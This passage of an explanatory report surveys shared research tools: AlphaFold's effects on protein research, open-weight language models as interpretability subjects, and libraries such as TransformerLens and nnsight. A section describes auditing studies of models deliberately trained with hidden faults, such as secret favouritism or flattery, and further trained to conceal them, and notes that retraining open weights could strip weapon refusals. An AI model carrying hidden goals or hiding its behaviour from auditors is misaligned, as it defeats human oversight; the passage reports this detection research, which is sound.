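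After the release, papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on solved ones. The range reflects different ways of counting papers that deal with several proteins. By 2024 the relative rise was 35 to 40 per cent.

A relative rise doesn't necessarily mean more research overall. The estimates in Hill and Stein's March 2026 draft imply that after the release, the yearly number of papers fell to about 60 per cent of its earlier level for solved proteins and about 72 per cent for unsolved ones. That is a 20 per cent rise for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones (72/60). Both counts probably fell because the curators who link papers to proteins had not yet reached many recent papers. The result is evidence about which proteins researchers studied, but can't show whether protein research as a whole grew.

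The March draft also found that unsolved proteins had been gaining slightly on solved ones before AlphaFold. The April version leaves out proteins without a prediction and identifies solved ones differently, and its pre-AlphaFold trend is flat. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if experimenters had solved a more distant relative, the estimated rise fell to between 7 and 17 per cent but remained statistically significant.

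Citations only partly support the idea that AlphaFold was the cause. Papers on unsolved proteins cite the main AlphaFold papers about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved proteins do, as one would expect if the predictions were leading researchers to study unsolved proteins. But only about 2 per cent of all protein papers from 2024 cite AlphaFold. If it caused a 35 per cent rise in papers on unsolved proteins, about a quarter of that year's papers on them would not exist without it (35 ÷ 135), yet at most about 3 per cent of them cite it. Hill and Stein suggest that many users don't cite the database. That is plausible for something people look up in a minute, but the gap is large enough that other causes may have contributed.

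Hill and Stein also compared unsolved proteins just below and just above 15 amino acids, because AlphaFold's database leaves out proteins shorter than that. Research on the longer proteins, which had predictions, rose about 14-fold relative to the shorter ones. The 95 per cent interval for 2024 runs from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the estimate supports the direction of the main result but not its size.

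### Why experimenters kept working

AlphaFold's free predictions do not appear to have reduced experimental work on protein structures. Laboratories deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank at about the same rate after the July 2021 release as before. By early 2024, more than 60 per cent of new deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals also continued to publish experimental structures at a similar rate.

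Part of the reason is that a prediction usually shows a protein in its default shape, but a biologist may need to know what shape it takes when it binds to a drug or another protein. Predictions can also be wrong even where AlphaFold gives them a very high confidence score. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 structures in which about 10 per cent of the amino acids with such scores were clearly out of place. Another possible reason is that people with years of training in a technique prefer to keep using it.

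Experimenters also began using the predictions. In X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method for finding a protein's shape, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the shape. This is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, researchers used it for just under half of the structures with no similar solved protein. Afterwards, its use in this group rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, when researchers used the technique on these proteins and named their starting structure, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

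Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), of the policy research group Innovation Growth Lab, found a much larger change in experimental output. In *AI in Science*, they compared researchers who built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists and with people who built on other recent advances in the field. Researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than the baseline, a larger difference than for the other advances.

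This is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures deposited stayed flat. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold2. If those groups would otherwise have deposited about a third fewer structures, AlphaFold raised the total by only about 7 per cent, which is easy to miss in data that vary from quarter to quarter.

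The 45 to 49 per cent may also overstate the effect, because researchers choose whether to use AlphaFold, and ambitious or well-funded laboratories may be quicker to do so. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Hill and Stein's comparison avoids self-selection because it follows proteins rather than researchers. Google DeepMind supported Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions and published the code.

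### Did research become more adventurous?

Sun and colleagues used the same archive of experimental structures to measure how often researchers chose unfamiliar proteins. They called a structure novel if nobody had solved a protein with a sequence at least roughly 70 per cent identical, allowing a year's grace for projects already under way. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

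The change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold makes confident predictions, and among papers that cite it. Papers that don't cite it showed no clear break in the trend. Comparing proteins with confident and unconfident predictions gives better evidence of AlphaFold's effect than comparing papers that do and don't cite it, because researchers who had already chosen an unfamiliar protein had more reason to use AlphaFold and cite it.

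Sun and colleagues also examined biologists who use protein structures but don't solve them. They used a language model to identify papers that used structural information. By 2025, the share of these papers dealing with genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend in other gene papers would predict. This agrees with Hill and Stein. Software found the gene names in the papers automatically, so delays in manual curation can't explain the result.

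But this comparison also has a problem, because the share of papers using structural information could rise even if nobody had changed what they studied. Before AlphaFold, someone writing about a protein with no known structure had little structural information to use. Now they can add a predicted structure to a paper they would have written anyway, and the language model may then classify it as using structural information. Hill and Stein's count doesn't have this problem because it includes papers whether or not they use a structure.

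All three studies find that predictions have supported experiments and drawn some attention to less familiar proteins. They differ on volume mainly because Hill and Stein look at the whole field's deposits, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson at individual users, and Sun and colleagues at the share of work that is novel.

A fourth study contradicts part of the earlier findings. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each protein's structure AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For proteins that it covers fully, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41 per cent. Most of the increase came from further work on familiar proteins, such as structures showing a protein bound to another molecule. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that appeared were more often of proteins similar to ones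 that experimenters had already solved. Structures with entirely new folds became less common.

Some of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues comes from how each study defines novelty. Mohnen and Gans treat a protein that shares 60 per cent of its sequence with a solved one as close to existing knowledge, but Sun and colleagues count it as novel. They also count a halt in a falling share as a gain. But these differences don't fully explain the conflict, because Sun and colleagues found the improvement among confidently predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures. The evidence that AlphaFold widened research is therefore stronger for biologists who use structures than for those who solve them.

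### A games accessory and a satellite archive

Outside biology, cheaper tools have also changed who does research. Microsoft released the Kinect, a motion sensor for its games console, in 2010. Hackers soon worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap way to track movement. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2017), Florenta Teodoridis found that the fall in cost reduced research teams' need for specialists in motion sensing and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part. Teams that no longer needed someone to build a motion sensor could presumably include someone with a new use for it instead.

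The hack supports the idea that a cheap shared instrument brings in outsiders. It is useful evidence because Microsoft had not released the sensor in response to demand from researchers. But if outsiders partly replace specialists, a field's membership can change without the field growing, so counting only newcomers would not show whether it grew.

Making an existing resource free can greatly increase its use. The Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, and in 2008 the US Geological Survey stopped charging for the images. Use then rose exponentially, according to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*, which counts 27,392 papers on Landsat by 2020. The European Space Agency later adopted the same policy for its Copernicus satellites.

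The paper count has the same weaknesses as the one for fluorescent proteins. The timing is more informative, because the Landsat archive was already decades old, whereas green fluorescent protein was a new tool when Chalfie shared it. A sharp rise after 2008 therefore suggests that the price was the cause, although computers that could handle large sets of images were also getting cheaper. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan examined the effect of better access to Landsat in a 2020 study. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold widened the range of proteins under study, which they consider consistent with the Landsat study.

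### Where the effect stops

The evidence across these cases is strongest that shared tools change the direction of research. The Cre-lox mice led to new research topics, and AlphaFold drew attention to proteins that biologists had neglected. There is less evidence that shared tools bring new people into a field. The Kinect brought specialists into teams outside their own area, but the AlphaFold studies track proteins, papers and established researchers, so they don't show how many people entered protein research because of AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson link almost two million researchers to AlphaFold2, but most of them only through papers that cite papers citing it.

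The total number of papers is the hardest thing for a shared tool to increase. Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 published only 2.5 per cent more papers than the baseline, even though they submitted many more protein structures. A scientist who saves months on one step still has to spend time on the others.

Drug research may show the same limit. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so an early step is to test which small molecules bind to it. Hill and Stein counted published tests of this kind and found no significant shift towards previously unsolved proteins. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the estimate in the March draft was a rise of about 21 per cent, much the same as for basic research, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −5 to 53 per cent. Also, only about 1 per cent of the proteins had any published tests, and drug companies keep many of their results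 private.

If there really was no shift, the most likely reason is that researchers lacked other knowledge they needed. Before a company tests thousands of molecules on a protein, it wants to know what the protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease. Finding out takes experiments in cells and animals, which AlphaFold can't replace. It is less likely that experimenters had already solved the structures of most proteins that matter for medicine, since an NIH programme estimates that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them.

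Some of the missing biological research may be starting to appear. By 2024, papers connecting previously unsolved proteins with disease had risen by at least 60 per cent relative to those on solved proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found mixed results for applied research. Papers that build on AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical research, but the researchers and laboratories using it saw no clear increase in clinical citations of their work.

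Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation shows how much work remains after a prediction. Her laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins in a group that recognises Bouncer. They then had to test the idea in the laboratory, and published the result in 2024, three years after the AlphaFold database opened.

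## Which AI models serve interpretability as common organisms?

Most biologists who use AlphaFold need only the structures it predicts, but interpretability researchers need to get at the numbers inside a model.

Researchers can't examine the inner workings of most commercial models. People who use closed models like the ones behind ChatGPT send text through a website or a paid interface and get text back. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that nobody can do mechanistic interpretability with only this kind of access.

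With open weights, researchers can run the model and record every activation. They can train a probe, a small program that predicts a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) describes an example in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, where Ferrando and Costa-Jussà found a mechanism that makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. When they pushed the relevant activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the model switched between singular and plural verbs.

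Open weights also let researchers see the probability of every possible next word, while a text reply shows only the words the system picked. Michaelov and colleagues imagine a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling, even if neither is its first choice. Finally, researchers can retrain an open model and compare it with the original.

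### Weights, data and checkpoints

A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep back everything about how it trained the model. In this table, each row adds to what the rows above it provide:

| What outsiders get | What they can do | A question they can study |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies only | Test what the system writes | Can any model do this task at all? |
| Weights and code to run them | Read and change activations, retrain | Which activations make a verb plural? |
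| Training data | Search what the model learned from | Had the model already seen the test? |
| Checkpoints, copies saved during training | Follow the model as it learns | When did this ability appear? |
| Several training runs with different random starts | Compare the resulting models | Does the same mechanism form every time? |

Many popular models reach only the second row. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cautions against equating open weights with open science. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models, with public data, training code and checkpoints.

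Public data and code allow experiments that weights alone don't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied what a model is like when an odd habit, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, comes from its ordinary training. They took a version of OLMo with about a billion weights, changed some of the data from a late training stage, and reran that stage. With only the weights, they could have added the habit afterwards but could not have rerun the original stage.

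### From BERT to Pythia

BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, was the first language model that large numbers of researchers examined in this way. It fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Researchers analysed it so much that they called the work "BERTology". Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 papers on the grammatical abilities of language models, and BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the results, or 58 per cent with its close variants. They think researchers chose BERT because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions.

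The number of papers in the review rose quickly after BERT appeared and peaked in 2022. But the review includes only transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017, so the rise is weaker evidence for BERT's influence than it looks. Researchers had already been probing older networks, work that Barez and colleagues say flourished from 2016 to 2019. BERT gave these researchers a common subject, much as carbon nanotubes did for people already working on carbon.

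BERT is a poor stand-in for chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, also works this way. Its smallest version, GPT-2 small, is easy to run because its 124 million weights take up only about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. It became the standard subject for studying circuits, the groups of parts that together perform a task. In one well-known case, researchers traced how it predicts "Mary" after text like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

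OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training data, so researchers could not study how it had learned. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI built Pythia to make such study possible. The suite contains models of many sizes, with checkpoints saved throughout training, so researchers can see when an ability appears and how large a model must be to acquire it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes two of the smaller models, which have 160 million and 410 million weights. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) over 143,000 steps.

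Other researchers train tiny models, like the one that learned modular addition. Some convert a simple program directly into weights. Sharkey and colleagues explain that this gives researchers a known answer to check an interpretability method against, which no natural organism can offer. They also warn that methods that work on toy models may fail on the systems people worry about.

### Which models researchers use now

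Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to extract the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to June 2026. Of these, 22,883 used at least one large open-weight model of the kind that followed BERT:

| Developer | Papers using its open models | Share of the 22,883 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (mainly Llama) | 15,126 | 66% |
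| Alibaba (Qwen) | 8,788 | 38% |
| Mistral AI | 5,359 | 23% |
| Google | 4,372 | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 3,815 | 17% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the median paper used three open models. So these researchers have settled on a small panel of models, whereas Morgan's group worked on a single species. The most common model sizes are 7 and 8 billion weights.

These figures cover all language research, including studies that don't examine a model's internals. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, is more relevant. Most of its entries concern papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the most studied language models were Llama, GPT and Mistral. Most of the findings made by changing something inside a model came from open models.

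Recent interpretability papers use both old and new models. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, using sparse autoencoders that others had published for all three. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on why models miscount letters, uses Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests 41 models from those three families plus Pythia and OLMo 2.

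The wider public's choices are different. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026, about twice as many as for Llama. It also found that the larger version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's recent open model, was used unusually heavily for its size, but gpt-oss is not among the main subjects of the interpretability papers above. Downloads are a poor guide to research use, partly because automated software tests download small models repeatedly.

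### Models with deliberate faults

AI safety researchers also use "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Such a model is more like an oncomouse than the standard fly. Researchers use it to test detection methods, because they already know what is wrong with the model and can check whether a method finds it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a large set of these models in *AuditBench*. They started with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 and chose 14 faults, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. They installed each fault in two ways, training one model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the fault, and another on 40,000 invented documents describing a model with the fault. Many of the resulting models revealed their fault when asked, so they gave each model one of two kinds of further training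 to discourage this. This produced four versions of each fault, or 56 models in total. They also published versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, along with the training data and code.

They then had an AI agent question each Llama model and make ten guesses about its fault. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It has another model write many passages for the faulty model to continue, and doesn't require access to the faulty model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little, which is evidence against their usefulness to an automated investigator, though a skilled person might get more out of them.

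Others soon reused the set. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a small add-on that makes a model describe its own trained behaviour. The add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time on AuditBench, against 53 per cent for the next-best method. *WaXup* (2026) describes a different way of training such add-ons and uses the Qwen versions to test whether the add-ons work on unfamiliar faults. Both papers could compare their methods with earlier ones because the models and the standard test were public.

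A set of faulty models can have errors of its own, as the yeast collection did. Before using 13 of the Qwen models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each had its stated fault. The fault had to appear in more than half of the replies to prompts designed to provoke it, and clearly more often than in ordinary Qwen. Only seven models passed. The other six may still have their faults in a weaker form, but a method that fails to find those faults isn't necessarily bad.

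The way researchers install a fault also affects how easily others can find it. Szablewski and colleagues installed three harmless habits using seven methods and adjusted the training so that most of the models showed a given habit about equally often. Detection rates still varied widely. Habits that came from changes to the original training data were often harder to find than habits added afterwards, which suggests that many published tests are too easy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted faults will also help with natural ones.

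Training damages some faulty models in other ways too, and this damage may be why an interpretability tool fails on them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 small models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and some gave no reasons even when asked for them. Their scores for general conversation had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues then trained new versions by a gentler method. One common interpretability tool tended to show the rules more clearly in the versions whose general abilities had improved most.

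They also suggest blending the faulty model with the original, weight by weight:

new weight = (1 − *q*) × original weight + *q* × faulty weight

If a weight is 0.2 in the original and 0.6 in the faulty model, *q* = 0.75 gives a weight of 0.5. A lower *q* preserves more of the original's abilities but weakens the fault, so researchers must find a value that keeps enough of both.

### How a model compares with the standard fly

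Unlike flies, an ordinary open model does not have to be bred or maintained. A model with 8 billion weights is a file of about 16 gigabytes that anyone can copy almost for free, so other researchers can rerun an experiment on the same model. For example, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study on the same two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, before extending it to Llama 3.1.

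Exact copies of a model can still produce different results. Michaelov and colleagues point out that differences in hardware and software can change a model's output, as can storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Researchers also have to record which model they used, just as fly researchers have to name the strain. Dong and colleagues found that 19 per cent of mentions of open models don't give the size.

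Closed models are much less dependable as shared subjects. Of the papers that used one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent used at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3 per cent used at least one that the provider had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. A provider can also change a model without withdrawing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023.

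Open models don't disappear in this way, but newer ones quickly replace them. Lambert and Brand tracked which models people chose as the basis for new adapted versions. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026, while Qwen's had reached 69 per cent. Geneticists could study the fly for decades because it stayed much the same, but AI developers keep changing how they build and train models, so a correct account of GPT-2 may become less useful for understanding current models. Researchers still use GPT-2 seven years after its release, partly because they can build on what others have learned about it.

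### The strongest models and the misuse objection

The strongest AI models are closed, and the best open ones are some months behind. But most researchers don't study the best open models. The median open model in Dong and colleagues' survey has 8 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025, has 671 billion. Large models need expensive hardware, and research on models with more than 70 billion weights is concentrated in fewer institutions than research on smaller ones. Releasing a stronger model therefore helps only the interpretability researchers who can afford to run it.

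Releasing a model's weights may also help people who want to do harm. A company that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI both filter some that relate to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It can also cut off a user or withdraw the model. The company can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's computer. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. If 6,000 conversations can give a large model a new fault, as in AuditBench, a similar effort might remove its refusal to help with a weapon.

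However, Dong and colleagues argue that filters sometimes block legitimate scientists, who have no adequate substitute for the strongest models. This is a good reason to improve the filters or give vetted researchers special access, but it doesn't make published weights safer.

A better reply is that the danger depends on what a release adds to what people can already get. Publishing another model like GPT-2 small would give an attacker almost nothing, and the same is probably true of most models interpretability researchers now use. This reply is much weaker for a model that would be the most capable one available to download. Nobody could recall it if it turned out more dangerous than its developer expected.

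Researchers might not need the weights if someone else ran the model and let them read and change its activations. Michaelov and colleagues describe public services in the United States and Europe that already do this for open models. A company could offer the same for a closed model and keep its filters in place, though Michaelov and colleagues know of none that provides internal activations. Researchers would depend on the company to keep the model running and could lose access in the middle of a study.

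## What do open-source interpretability libraries do, and whom do they let in?

A published model is a file of numbers, and researchers need code to examine it. Neel Nanda wrote the library TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In its documentation, he recalls finding excellent free software for using and training models but very little for looking inside them. Anthropic's researchers had an internal tool for this, Garcon, while most people elsewhere wrote new code for each experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's tools, describes the same gap.

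Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022 and based its main features on Garcon. Ordinary code runs a model from start to finish and discards most activations along the way. TransformerLens puts a named access point, or "hook point", on every activation. One command runs the model on a sentence and saves all the activations. Another changes an activation as the model computes it, and the rest of the model uses the new value. In *Transformer Lens*, an early introduction to the library, Nanda says he wanted as little time as possible between having an idea and seeing the result.

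The library also gives different models the same layout. Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp* that GPT-2's layers are named "transformer.h" but Llama's are named "model.layers", so code for one fails on the other. TransformerLens at first solved this by rewriting every model in its own code, which took so much work that it covered only about two dozen model families by 2024, and requests for new ones accumulated. Version 3.0 instead keeps each model's original code and adds an adapter that translates the names. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this version supports 48 families and 9,000 models, or nearly 190 models per family, so most must be variants of one another.

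### Activation patching on one sentence

Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another to see which ones change the output. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* demonstrates it on GPT-2 small with the kind of two-name sentence described earlier. In the clean sentence, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should predict "John" as the next word. In the corrupted sentence, John gives the milk, so the answer should be "Mary".

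The model gives every possible next word a score, and a higher score means a more probable word. The researcher subtracts Mary's score from John's. Suppose the difference is 3.0 for the clean sentence and −2.0 for the corrupted one. (The real values in the notebook are about 4.3 and −2.7.) The researcher saves the activations from the clean run, then runs the corrupted sentence, but at one layer and one word puts in the saved activation. If the difference is now 1.5, the patching score is

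(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−2.0)) ÷ (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 0.7

A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The notebook repeats the test about 200 times to cover every layer and word. In the early layers only the giver's name matters, because no other word differs between the two sentences. Around layers 7 and 8 the model moves the information to the last word, where it makes its prediction.

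The 0.7 is evidence of cause, because changing this one activation moved the model 70 per cent of the way from one answer to the other. A probe can only show that the information is present. The score doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the answer is stored there. Scores for different places needn't add up to 1, because an activation in one layer may pass the same information to the next, and both can then score highly. The score also doesn't show that the model needs this activation. To test that, the researcher would have to put the corrupted activation into the clean run. A different pair of sentences might also give a different score.

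Patching also can't detect anything that works the same way in both runs. The next word in both sentences should be a name, so the test misses whatever makes the model choose a name over a word like "the". Nanda similarly notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that comparing the two names' scores in this task assumes the model will predict a name.

### Borrowing a model too large to own

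Nanda's library suits people with little hardware, because many open problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. But a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers in *NNsight and NDIF*. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 per cent. Much better open models were available, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that cost and engineering were part of the problem.

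The nnsight library records the steps of an experiment before running any of them. The researcher can then run the steps on their own computer or, by changing one setting, send them to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University in Boston that keeps large models loaded. NDIF's server inserts the steps into the model's computation and returns only the results the researcher requested. Petals, an older service, has to send activations to the user's computer and back whenever the user wants to change them, and patching activations took much longer on it. In tests by nnsight's developers, using NDIF was faster than loading and running a model on one's own machine for models with about 3 billion weights or more.

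The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF with a $9 million grant, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF with the instruments that other sciences share. It resembles an observatory in that outsiders send in a plan and get data back without owning the telescope, though their experiments are more like work at a microscope, since they look inside the model and can alter it. NDIF can run several people's experiments on one loaded model because none of them permanently changes it, whereas a telescope can point at only one part of the sky at a time. If NDIF closed, anyone with enough hardware could rebuild it from its public code and the models' public weights, an option that users of a closed observatory don't have.

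Enough hardware is still hard to get. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 chips, and the eight most powerful together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and needs about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so those eight chips can't hold two models of that size at once.

The nnsight library is free worldwide, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says that the publicly funded computers are for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. People who can't program can run experiments through a web page. NDIF hosts only open models.

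### Tools for features, circuits and speed

Other libraries are more specialised. *SAE Lens* describes a library for training sparse autoencoders and downloading ones that others have trained. These small networks rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few recognisable features. Circuit-tracer, which came out of work by Anthropic and its research fellows, draws a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output. Patching tests one place at a time, so the graph can help researchers decide what to patch.

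These tools increasingly rely on one another. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer, which once worked only with selected models, now uses nnsight to work with any model in the standard library from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. The user must supply a short list matching up the names of the model's parts.

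Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, was using nnsight for several models in January 2026. By the end of August it had released its own library, interp-engine, built to run all of its services. Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) reports that the library offers 34 standard access points and handles more than 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's code on one large DeepSeek model. This is Neuronpedia's own benchmark, and the gain matters more to a busy website than to someone patching GPT-2 small. The switch suggests that a community can replace a library much faster than geneticists could replace the fly.

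### Counting users

The tracking site DepScope recorded 19,350 downloads of TransformerLens (*transformer-lens* page) and 18,241 of SAELens (*sae-lens* page) in a week at the end of April 2026. A year earlier, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page listed 16,800 SAELens downloads a *month*, so the rate rose more than fourfold.

Adding the two libraries' download counts together would count some installations twice, because SAELens depends on TransformerLens and installing it usually downloads both. In principle, people who wanted SAELens could account for up to 94 per cent of TransformerLens's downloads (18,241 ÷ 19,350). Automated tests also download packages repeatedly, as they do models.

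Public code is better evidence of use. In a 2025 comment on the fundraising site Manifund, one supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and the AI safety group Redwood Research. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used its service or nnsight. This total doesn't show how many of the papers needed NDIF's remote computers, because anyone can run nnsight on a small model on their own computer.

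None of these counts shows whether the users were newcomers. The TransformerLens documentation features eight pieces of research, and Nanda, who created the library, is an author of five, so the list mostly shows that the library helped him. The same page has better evidence in its link to a project by Joseph Bloom, a user who later helped run TransformerLens and SAELens. Callum McDougall also wrote the interpretability exercises for ARENA, a training course, around TransformerLens, and calls the library invaluable in creating it. The course probably matters as much as the code, because a beginner who can save every activation in GPT-2 still has to learn which ones are worth looking at.

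### Who keeps the code working

Nanda stopped maintaining TransformerLens some time ago. In the spring of 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over. Meyer says in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he began part time. In February 2026 Meyer stepped back, and Jonah Larson, who had worked with him on other software, became the main maintainer.

Funding for TransformerLens has come in small amounts. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* lists $90,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, in April 2024. The following year, Meyer asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his time and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. $30,000 in total would have kept the library going through 2025. Nanda funded the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had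 full-time funding until the end of the year.

Those two sums total $120,000, and NDIF's grant is 75 times as much. NDIF should cost far more, because it also has to run a computing service and a training programme. But hundreds of projects relied on a library whose upkeep depended on a two-month appeal. The fly and worm databases have had similar trouble paying for maintenance.

Maintainers also get little academic credit. The citation recommended in the TransformerLens documentation is Nanda and Bloom (2022). It omits Meyer, who designed most of version 3.0, and Larson, who finished it. Like the rule in Morgan's group, this practice rewards whoever first made something work, and it gives an engineer who needs publications little reason to spend a year on upkeep. The nnsight conference paper has 20 authors, so a citation of the software counts for all of them. NDIF asks users to email when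 they publish, which helps it show funders what their money achieved.

Credit for activation patching is unsettled. Nanda's notebook attributes the technique to a paper by Kevin Meng and David Bau, but the nnsight paper, which Bau co-wrote, cites earlier work from 2020 by Vig and colleagues.

### When the library is wrong

Larson writes that every difference between TransformerLens's old copies of models and the originals was "a latent source of bugs". Some of those bugs reached users. According to the notes for version 2.9.0 in TransformerLens' *Releases*, several models now behaved more like the originals, and one family that had been producing "weird outputs" received a fix. Anyone who had used an earlier version to study those models had studied something slightly different from what the models' developers released.

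Using the original code brings other risks. Dumas describes an update to Hugging Face's library that changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return. Before the update, a layer returned a package whose first item was the activations for every sentence in the batch. Afterwards it returned the activations alone. A program that still took the first item would get the activations for only the first sentence, often without an error message. Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. His library, nnterp, tests each model as it loads and caught the problem on the first day.

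Simplifications can also cause confusion. By default, older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading to make them easier to analyse. One adjustment shifts all the next-word scores to average zero, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. This doesn't change the probabilities or the difference between John's score and Mary's, so it doesn't affect the patching score. But a researcher who compares single scores across libraries will get different numbers from the same model. Version 3.0 makes these adjustments only if the user requests them, so papers need to report the TransformerLens version and settings.

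Neither Dumas nor Lin names a published finding that had to change, so it is hard to say how much damage such errors have done. They should be easier to correct than the faulty yeast strains, because if a paper's code is public, anyone can rerun it with a corrected library, without remaking a mutant.

Comparing libraries helps find errors, but only if the libraries are independent. TransformerLens 3.0 and nnterp both run Hugging Face's code, so an error there could affect both in the same way. interp-engine runs models with a different program, vLLM, by default, which makes it a better check. Lin says Neuronpedia compared its results with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several wrong outputs from the other tools.

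### Do coding agents make a common library unnecessary?

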